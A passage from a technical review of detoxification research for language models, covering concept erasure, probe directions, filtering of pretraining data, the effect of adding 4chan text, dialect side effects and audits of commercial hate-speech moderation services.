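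REPO targets a nonlinear classifier, a more ambitious goal than LEACE's, but it has no comparable guarantee. The discriminator may fail because the information is gone, or because a network with 16 hidden units is too weak to find it. Sepahvand and colleagues don't report training a new probe on the edited model to check which.

### How well REPO works

On GPT-2 Small, continuations of the toxic examples had an average Perspective score of about 0.28 before any edit. The score fell to 0.096 after REPO, compared with 0.139 after NPO, 0.151 after DPO, and 0.153 after RMU, which pushes the activations of toxic text toward a random direction. REPO's advantage was smaller on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, where it scored 0.21 and NPO scored 0.24. REPO's scores stayed below those of the alternatives in every test where Sepahvand and colleagues tried to bring the toxic behaviour back.

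REPO also did little damage by the usual measures. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, rose from 18 to 71 for the toxic continuations but barely changed for Wikipedia text. But the largest model in the study was Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters and no safety training. Sepahvand and colleagues chose small models to examine them closely, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a current chatbot.

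They present REPO as erasing a capability that DPO only suppresses, but their measurements show a less sharp contrast. REPO changed the model's weights more than DPO did overall, but the key and value vectors of the toxic units stayed almost the same. The main change was in how strongly those units activated. This resembles the bypass that Lee and colleagues found after DPO, though REPO's version seems considerably harder to undo.

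### Where REPO's definition of toxicity came from

The REPO experiment depended on a definition of toxicity at six points.

| Part of the experiment | What counted as toxic |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | What human annotators labelled toxic |
| The probe | Whatever distinguished those comments in GPT-2's activations |
| The training pairs | What GPT-2 wrote while the probe pushed it toward toxicity |
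| The discriminator's labels | Every token of such a text, including "the" |
| The "toxic units" in the analysis | Units aligned with a toxicity probe |
| The test results | What Perspective gave a high score |

Neither paper mentions anyone reading the training pairs to check them. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations with PPLM, a technique that adjusts a model's activations at each word to raise the text's score on a chosen classifier. The non-toxic continuations came from the unmodified model, which always picked the most likely next word. So the two texts in a pair differ in how the model produced them as well as in toxicity. The discriminator could learn to detect awkward phrasing caused by PPLM, or the repetition that is common when a small model picks words this way.

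Sepahvand and colleagues reply that artificial pairs isolate toxicity because they keep topic and length similar. The lower scores on RealToxicityPrompts give this claim some support, since those prompts were not generated with PPLM. A stronger check would use PPLM to produce both continuations, with the probe steering one toward toxicity and another classifier steering the other toward some harmless property.

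They also defend their use of a single grader, arguing that REPO never trains against Perspective and that the changes inside the model show it does more than improve a score. Training directly against the grader would have been worse. But the labelled comments came from Jigsaw, as Perspective did, so the grader probably misses many of the same kinds of toxicity as the labels. Polite contempt, for example, could be largely absent from the training pairs and still get a low toxicity score in the test. The analysis of the model's internals doesn't avoid this problem either, because a probe decided which units counted as toxic.

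Other methods from 2026 use different classifiers, with similar consequences. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, scored a model's own continuations with an off-the-shelf classifier and labelled a token toxic if removing it lowered the score enough. They then computed how changes in the last-layer activation affect the probability of each toxic token $y$. When the output layer is linear, this gradient is

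$$w_y-\sum_v p_v w_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the model's output vector for token $v$ and $p_v$ is the probability it gives that token. The method removes the main directions among these gradients, which are the directions that favour particular words. A sentence that stays contemptuous whichever word one deletes contributes nothing to them. The edit reduced the toxicity of Mistral 7B by 38% according to Detoxify, which may also miss contempt of this kind.

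### The single direction behind 55 kinds of harm

Subtracting one direction is enough only if toxicity, or harm more broadly, has one main direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem to have found one. They trained a linear probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 55 categories of harmful prompt, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, and were the same for all 55 probes.

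The probes averaged 90% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 directions, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length in every layer but one. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a space with very few dimensions.

The shared comparison set could produce a pattern like this by itself. Write the mean activation for category $k$ as $c+d_k$, where $c$ is common to all the harmful prompts, and write $b$ for the mean of the ordinary prompts. The difference in means is then

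$$s_k=(c-b)+d_k,$$

and the term $c-b$ appears in all 55 directions. (The probes' weights aren't exactly differences in means, but they should have a similar common part.) If $c-b$ has length $L$, and the $d_k$ have length $\ell$ and are at right angles to it and to each other, the largest dimension accounts for a share

$$\frac{55L^2+\ell^2}{55\,(L^2+\ell^2)}$$

of the total squared length.

Using the same ten ordinary prompts for every category creates a dominant direction even if harmful and ordinary prompts don't differ at all. In that case, every group of ten is a random draw from one pool, and each group's mean is slightly off by chance. The ordinary prompts' chance error enters all 55 directions and is about as large as each category's own error, so $L=\ell$ and the share is 51%. With a separate set of ordinary prompts for each category, the share would be only about 2%.

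Chance alone doesn't explain 95%, however. That requires $L$ to be about 4.3 times $\ell$, so the harmful prompts as a group must really differ from the Alpaca prompts. The difference could be harm, but it could also be style or subject, because the two sets of prompts come from different collections. Some of the study's other results suggest that harm is not the whole explanation:

- One of the 55 categories is tax planning, which has little in common with racial hate except that both come from the same collection.
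- Grouping the 55 directions by similarity reproduced the collection's own broader categories no better than chance.
- The words that the probe for racial hate scored highest in one layer included "quantify", "within" and "better".
- On a different set of harmful prompts and a set of maths problems, the probes' combined accuracy averaged only 65%.

One could settle this by running the same procedure on 55 harmless categories, such as cooking and gardening, all taken from one source and compared with the same ten Alpaca prompts. If a single direction appeared again, it would have little to do with harm.

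After Shah and colleagues projected out each probe's direction, new linear probes still reached about 87% accuracy because the edit was incomplete. A probe's weights usually don't point along the difference in means, because training also takes account of how the entries of the activation vary together. Removing the direction of the weights therefore leaves a gap between the means, which the next probe can use. LEACE closes that gap by construction. Shah and colleagues suggest instead that the categories have a more complex, nonlinear structure, but that would not explain why linear probes still worked.

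Removing all 55 directions raised the number of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts from 89 to 91, a difference that could easily be chance. Subtracting a large fixed multiple of the dominant direction worked much better, and in the best case every answer was safe. But subtraction can push activations far past the point where the direction is absent. This result therefore shows that the direction affects the model's answers, perhaps because subtracting it makes the model refuse more often. It doesn't show that removing the direction removes the model's ability to give harmful answers.

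### Failed and weak toxicity directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, could not find a usable toxicity direction using ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups. When they removed a direction computed as a difference in means, the model no longer refused outright but still did not write toxic text. They computed another direction from the differences between two models' activations, and removing it made the output unintelligible.

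The experiment seems to have tested whether removing a direction would make the model more willing to write toxic text, which is the opposite of detoxification's goal, so it provides little evidence about whether the direction could have been used to reduce toxicity. The results suggest that the difference between toxic and benign statements in a chatbot's activations is partly connected with refusal, so removing the direction could weaken a safeguard.

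Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured how far apart hateful and other texts lie to begin with. They ran 100 tweets of each kind from the 2020 US election through two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT. They then divided the average distance between texts from different groups by the average distance within groups, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was about 1.4 both for computer science and Shakespeare and for two branches of computer science. For hateful and other tweets, it was 1.012 in both models.

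This measure can miss a difference that a linear probe would find easily. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 entries. Suppose that the entries are independent with a variance of one, and that the two groups' means are four standard deviations apart along a single direction. A linear classifier would then be right 97.7% of the time. But typical distances between groups would exceed those within groups by a factor of only

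$$\sqrt{1+\frac{4^2}{2\cdot 2880}}\approx 1.001,$$

because the other 2,879 dimensions swamp the difference. Real activations aren't this tidy, but a ratio of 1.012 clearly doesn't rule out a usable direction.

The labels may also explain some of the overlap. Ponde and colleagues print "Worship of dictator trump" as an example of "hate", and another of their examples uses profanity to ask for reasons to vote for him. Neither attacks a protected group. A model could distinguish perfectly between attacks on protected groups and everything else without separating such tweets from ordinary political ones.

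Directions also change from layer to layer. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained toxicity probes at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They therefore fitted a separate direction for each of nine layers and trained the model until toxic texts had almost no component along any of them. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% in four models, compared with 2% to 3% for an objective designed to remove dangerous knowledge. These studies support using several directions rather than one, but nobody has shown how many are needed or that any set of them covers hate speech.

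### What removing insults does to obscenity

Different kinds of toxicity also have different directions. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained a separate probe for each kind on GPT-2 Large, using the categories in a Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia comments. Their method subtracts the most relevant direction at each step. The table shows average Perspective scores for this method and for subtracting a single toxicity direction.

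| Type of prompt | Comments in the dataset | Unedited | Single direction | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 8,449 | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 7,877 | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 478 | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

Removing the single direction reduced the score by 48% for obscene prompts but by only 32% for identity hate, the category closest to hate speech. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of comments about identity in the training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by balancing the categories.

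The words closest to the separate direction for identity hate were mostly ordinary names for groups, including "gays", "lesbians" and "Jews" in different versions of the probe. Subtracting this direction probably makes the model less likely to mention these groups, whether the text is hostile or friendly.

The directions also overlap, so removing one affects the others. Let $u$ and $v$ be directions of length one with cosine $r$. Removing $v$ from $u$ leaves $u-rv$, and

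$$\|u-rv\|^2=1-2r^2+r^2=1-r^2,$$

so the remaining length is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, use this formula to study how removing one feature from a network damages another. The table applies it to the cosines from *DAPI*.

| Removed | Affected | Cosine | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Obscenity | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Insult | Identity hate | 0.44 | 0.90 |
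| Obscenity | Identity hate | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Insult | Threat | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Removing insults shortens the obscenity direction by about a third and the identity hate direction by a tenth. A platform that bans insults but tolerates swearing would therefore lose part of the obscenity direction, which it meant to keep.

Obscenity can still be easy to detect when the length is 0.65. In the earlier example, a classifier reached 97.7% accuracy with a gap of four standard deviations. If an edit shrinks that gap to 65% of its size and leaves the noise unchanged, the accuracy is still about 90%. The length also doesn't measure how much obscenity remains in what the model writes.

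One could try to remove insults and keep obscenity exactly as it was. Samanta and colleagues show that any linear edit that does this must magnify some activations by at least $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. To see why, take the part of $u$ at right angles to $v$ and scale it to length one:

$$w=\frac{u-rv}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

An edit that keeps $u$ and sends $v$ to zero must turn $w$ into $u/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For insults and obscenity, the factor $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is about 1.5, which is probably tolerable. At a cosine of 0.99 it would be about 7, and the edit would magnify noise along with everything else. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other. In small test networks where two features pointed in exactly opposite directions, using LEACE to remove one roughly doubled the network's error on the other.

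The overlap between insult and obscenity may come partly from the labels. In the Jigsaw data a comment can have both labels, and crude insults often do, so the two probes learn from many of the same texts. Cho and colleagues added a penalty for similar directions, but the cosine fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. If annotators had labelled swearing as obscene only when it wasn't aimed at anyone, the overlap would have been smaller, even in the same model.

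### Detoxification and African American English

An erased direction can also overlap with a dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods of reducing toxic output from GPT-2 Medium. These included PPLM, used here to steer the model away from toxicity, and GeDi, which uses a smaller language model to adjust the probability of each word. They trained the methods on Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset but dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic. The training data therefore excluded many of the comments on which annotators disagreed.

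They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. Before any edit, perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets. At the strongest setting of GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap grew with the strength of detoxification for every method they measured this way. Detoxification also raised perplexity on tweets that mentioned minority groups. PPLM multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets of this kind, compared with 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English.

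Crowd workers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, and most made the writing less fluent. The continuations of tweets in African American English were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style than the continuations of the other tweets.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often label it toxic, and many toxic comments name the minority groups they attack, so the methods learn to avoid both the dialect and the group names. The same unfamiliarity could have affected the crowd workers' judgments of the continuations, but the perplexity results, which don't depend on those judgments, show the same pattern.

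Recent erasure methods could easily have this problem without anyone noticing. The REPO and DAPI studies, Singh et al. and Atil et al. checked for side effects mainly with Wikipedia text or exam questions, which contain hardly any African American English. REPO's training pairs start from Wikipedia sentences too, so its anchoring loss does little to protect the dialect.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African American English. Accuracy differed by only about 1%, but the uncensored model gave even simpler explanations, with readability scores 11% higher. The ordinary model already adjusted its explanations to the dialect, and removing its safeguards seems to have exaggerated this. Safety training therefore doesn't always make a model treat the dialect worse. But the study compared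 only one pair of models and didn't measure how well they write the dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether steering could help a model continue a text in the dialect in which it began. Annotators thought the steered continuation matched the dialect better in 73% of comparisons, and the model showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Steering might therefore restore some of what detoxification removes. However, the human evaluation excluded posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms because models often refuse or rewrite them. Removing toxicity is most likely to damage the dialect in those posts. A more direct test would apply REPO or DAPI to a model, then measure its perplexity on the paired tweets that Xu and colleagues used, reporting results for tweets with reclaimed slurs separately.

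## Filtering toxic text out of training data

A developer can also try to keep toxicity out of a model by removing toxic text before training. Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive is far too large for people to check, so developers have to use software to filter out toxic pages.

The filters that need the least computing power check only a page's address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identified adult pages with UT1, a list of addresses that schools normally use to control what pupils can open. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a newer corpus that still excludes pages on this list. The filter in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) blocks 4.6 million domains and also scores each address by the words in it. Because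 these filters don't check the page's text, they let through a racist essay on an ordinary blog.

A word-list filter typically drops any page that contains a listed word, while a classifier scores each page or sentence for toxicity. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a language model rewrites toxic passages instead of deleting them, which keeps more of the information. This method still requires a decision about what is toxic.

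### The C4 word list

Google trained its T5 model on C4, a corpus of English web pages from April 2019. C4's makers dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and offensive words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to keep such words out of autocomplete suggestions.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. Dodge and colleagues clustered a sample of 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual clusters, while other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation,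 including some about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, and it may have misclassified web pages, which read quite differently from tweets. The list explains only part of the scarcity of African American English, which made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus and, on these figures, would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

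### Seven filters compared

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and then tested seven filters on Common Crawl pages from August 2024. They found about 128,000 mentions of well-known people in each of five samples and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They call a person "post-colonial" if that person comes from a formerly colonised country or belongs to a minority such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

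| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
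| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first five filters target toxicity. Four removed mentions of women at clearly higher rates than mentions of men of the same origin, and fastText's rate for women was two to three times its rate for men. Perspective, which flagged very few sentences, removed mentions of the groups at almost equal rates. Hatebase removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, although Stranisci and Hardmeier write that women are always the most affected.

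Part of the gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, but it was not among the most common in the unfiltered pages. A developer may have good reasons to drop those pages, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that doing so isn't necessarily harmful. But the removal rates alone can't show how much of the gap would remain without pornography. The figures for the C4 list probably understate its effect, because the benchmark removed single sentences, while C4's makers removed whole pages.

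The filters also flagged different text as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that fastText flagged, and the two overlapped on about a quarter of all the sentences that either one flagged. The most frequent matches from the C4 list were sexual words, while those from Hatebase included "slave" and "married to". Choosing between these tools therefore means choosing a definition of toxicity, but many developers don't describe their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on ten systems, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

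The last two filters in the table measure quality by comparing pages with a trusted source, and they do little against toxicity. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the remaining text was slightly more toxic than before. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) helps explain this. In its analysis, books scored high on both quality and toxicity, since well-edited novels contain plenty of swearing and sex.

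Even a page that deserves a high toxicity score may be mostly harmless. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit documents that had failed the Dolma corpus's toxicity filter. Sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly toxic made up only 16% of the text, while 46% was in sentences it scored below 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

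### What filtering does to the model

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* also tested filtering on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing more toxic text made the models' output less toxic but made the models worse at identifying toxic text. They also did slightly worse at answering unrelated questions, perhaps only because they had less text to learn from.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared filtering out toxic text with a control. Removing the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small corpus significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. So removing toxic text does reduce bias, at least in very small models, and the loss of performance came from having less text.

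*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering may hurt the performance of larger models more. With a large enough model and long enough training, unfiltered web text gave better results than any filtered version. But these were quality filters, and most of them discarded at least half the text, far more than a toxicity filter usually does.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

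In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the opposite of filtering. They suspected that a model which has rarely seen toxic text represents it poorly, and that this makes toxicity harder to remove later. To make the idea precise, they defined the entanglement of a feature $i$ with direction $v_i$ (of length one) as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

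the size of its cosine with the most similar other direction. At 0, one can change the feature without touching any other. At 1, some other feature lies on the same line, and any edit to one changes both.

They first trained tiny models on sequences from three repeating patterns over four symbols. This gave 12 features but only four dimensions in which to represent them, so the features had to share. For $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

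$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}=\sqrt{\frac{8}{44}}\approx 0.43.$$

When one pattern was rare in the toy experiment's training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the pattern became more common, their entanglement fell to about 0.8, the same level as for the other features. That is still high, because by the formula for overlapping directions, erasing one of two features with a cosine of 0.8 leaves only 60% of the other's length. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rare features are harder to separate, but it doesn't show that common ones are easy to separate.

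Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version learned from the same amount of C4 text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text, depending on the version. They trained each version twice. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

To see how well the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the 384 attention heads in a model, the parts that pass information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain is small, but the number of heads with especially high accuracy grew more noticeably, and those are the heads one would choose to steer. They infer from the probes that toxicity had become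 less entangled in these models too, but they didn't measure entanglement there because nobody can list all the features of a real language model.

### Toxicity after steering

Next they steered 30 heads away from toxicity while the models continued prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, toxicity is Perspective's score on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column is the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

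| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on some 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model. With steering, it was less toxic at every steering strength on ToxiGen. This benefit was largest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it shrank at higher percentages.

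Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity with directions that it also uses for more common concepts. Subtracting such a direction misses part of the toxicity and damages something else. A model that has learned the concept better represents it with separate directions, so the same subtraction removes more of the toxicity. LEACE can remove the linear trace of a label from any model, but this changes the output only if the model uses that trace to generate text.

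The comparison is less favourable to the 4chan model when steering raises the loss by similar amounts. Strong steering of the C4 model raised it to 2.88, and medium steering of the 4chan model raised it to 2.85. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The probes' labels also came from ToxiGen, so the improvement was largest on the kind of text used to find the directions.

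Results with DPO are better evidence, because DPO doesn't use those directions. After DPO, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scored 27.5 and 13.0 with almost the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed the same trend, but the differences were only about two points.

Anyone who releases the weights of such a model also has to consider that users can run it without the steering. Without steering, the model is more toxic than it would have been if its developer had never added 4chan data to the training set.

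### Four definitions of toxicity in one study

Li and colleagues used four definitions of toxicity. They state that they use Perspective's definition, and they scored the outputs with Perspective. They trained the probes on the attention heads with human labels from ToxiGen. To inspect what the models had learned, they trained further probes on Jigsaw's comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to each direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model, but the lists also contain ordinary names for groups, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. For the training data, they used a definition based only on the source, which treated 4chan as "completely toxic" and C4 as "completely clean".

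C4 is clean mainly in that its pages don't contain the listed words. The filter left in contempt expressed politely and removed many harmless pages. Adding 4chan therefore introduced hostility but also restored words that the filter had removed. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without the word-list filter, which could serve as a control. If toxicity were just as easy to steer away from in a model trained on that version, the benefit of adding 4chan would have come more from the restored words than from anything specific to 4chan.

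4chan also differs from C4 in slang, format and subject, so the model might have benefited from forum text in general rather than from toxicity. An experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this less likely. They continued training an Olmo model on a mixture that included Reddit sentences, which a classifier had labelled toxic or harmless. The toxic sentences improved the model's ability to recognise toxicity, but the harmless ones did not.

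The definitions matter most when they cover different texts. Suppose one group of people worries about slurs and another about polite claims that some ethnic group is inferior, and the added forum contains many more slurs than polite claims. The model learns the first concept well and the second poorly. Steering then removes slurs cleanly but does little about the polite claims, and Perspective, which often misses polite contempt, gives the output low toxicity scores. A developer would have to measure entanglement separately for each group's labels before saying that "toxicity" had become easier to remove.

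### Why filtering works better for specialised knowledge

Removing harmful text can make a model less safe in some respects. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained one model only on the safest category. After safety training and some further training on maths problems, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages to the safe text lowered the figure to 33.6%. One of the original pages was a factual caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a parent explaining to a child that lynchings were wrong, and this opening omits the place and year.

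Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every document caught by a word list, about 8% of the total. In another, they used a classifier to recheck some of those documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtered models did poorly on a test of the unwanted knowledge, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge.

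O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the two results differ because one concerns knowledge and the other a propensity. On their account, a model can't easily infer a specific laboratory fact if the few documents containing it are removed from its training data. Toxicity requires no precise facts, so a model that has learned the names of groups, some unflattering adjectives and English grammar can produce an insult absent from its training data. Their own models test only the claim about knowledge, but they also attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text. They found that filtering did not consistently make those models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, which fits the explanation.

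*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives a similar explanation, based on experiments on removing medical knowledge. The method labels individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the input but the model isn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them. At the largest scale tested, using placeholders left the model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing power.

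Models trained on data filtered with placeholders also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think refusal was easy to learn because the models only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones.

Knowledge filtering has limits too. *DETER* (2026) reports that its largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford found that flipping some labels at random made filtering much less effective, even when it increased errors only slightly. If two groups define hate speech differently, a filter that is accurate by one group's definition makes many errors by the other's. These errors are systematic, so collecting more labels from the first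 group would not fix them.

Hate speech falls on both sides of this distinction. Swearing at a group is mostly a propensity, but recognising a rare slur, a coded number or an allusion to a conspiracy theory takes specific knowledge. If the hypothesis is right, a hate speech filter could remove the knowledge needed to understand coded hatred while leaving the model able to write crude insults.

### Recognising hate under a new definition

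A filtered model may later have to judge posts under rules that didn't exist when it was trained. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* comes closest to testing whether it can. Its models were pretrained on filtered data, then learned to identify toxic text from three datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. On all three, the model pretrained without the least toxic documents did best, and filtering out toxic documents made identification worse.

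Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that filtering most impairs distinctions within the removed subject. Definitions of hate speech usually differ over distinctions of this kind, such as whether a hostile post incites or only insults, or whether it targets a protected group. A filtered model might detect that a post is unusual but be unable to make the distinction the new rule depends on.

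Giving the model the rule when it is used would only partly help, because a model can't apply a ban on slurs to a word it doesn't recognise as one. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use missing information when it was included in the prompt, so a moderator could add a glossary, but someone would have to know in advance which words to include. A developer who has kept the removed documents can also train the model further on them. Rathi and Radford expect this to be fairly cheap, though their evidence again comes from medicine.

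Wang and colleagues avoid the loss by letting the model read toxic text without learning to write it. Training normally rewards a model for predicting each token. Their method drops the reward for tokens in sentences that a classifier flags, but keeps those sentences as context for predicting what follows. To predict a reply to an insult, for example, the model has to learn something about the insult. The resulting model recognised toxic comments better than one trained on the same text in the ordinary way, and its output was much less toxic, as scored by Perspective.

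The classifier's mistakes still matter. If it wrongly flags a harmless sentence in African American English, the model can learn to understand the sentence, which a filter would have deleted, but gets no practice writing it. The model may therefore come to understand the dialect better than it can write it.

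## Audits of moderation systems and of reclaimed slurs

Many websites buy moderation from companies that keep the model, its training data and its guidelines secret. An outsider can still audit such a service by sending it texts and recording its answers. If the texts have trusted labels, the auditor can calculate the share of acceptable texts that the service flags (the false positive rate, or over-moderation) and the share of prohibited texts that it lets through (the false negative rate, or under-moderation). The auditor can then compare these rates for texts about different groups. This kind of audit requires only the system's outputs, so it also works on a language model from which someone claims to have removed hate speech.

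### Test texts that people agree on

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English texts for such audits. To learn where detectors go wrong, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The texts are divided into 29 groups. Those in eighteen groups express hatred in different ways, such as threats, slurs or disguised spelling. The other eleven groups contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, often with only a word or two changed. For example, a text declaring hatred for immigrants is changed to declare love for them.

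Perspective API caught 99% of the plainest statements of hatred, but it accepted only 28% of the reclaimed slurs and 16% of the texts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. A rival service, SiftNinja, accepted 80% of those quotations, but only because it flagged so little, and it caught only 8% of the plainest statements of hatred. An audit therefore needs both hateful and harmless texts.

Current language models do far better overall. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the definition that HateCheck uses, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.976. But only 81 of HateCheck's texts contain reclaimed slurs. A model that got all 81 wrong and everything else right would score 0.974, so the overall score is almost no evidence of how a model handles them.

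HateCheck also excludes disputed cases by design. Röttger and colleagues dropped texts on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, and left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a set of real comments, GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.682. The difference could come from the model's mistakes, noisy labels or annotators who understood hate speech differently, and we can't tell which from the score.

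### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five services between March and August 2024, using four datasets and more than five million queries. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain much implicit hate, which conveys contempt through stereotypes, irony or allusion instead of slurs. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is more explicit. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in per cent.

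| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 |
| Google Natural Language | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 |
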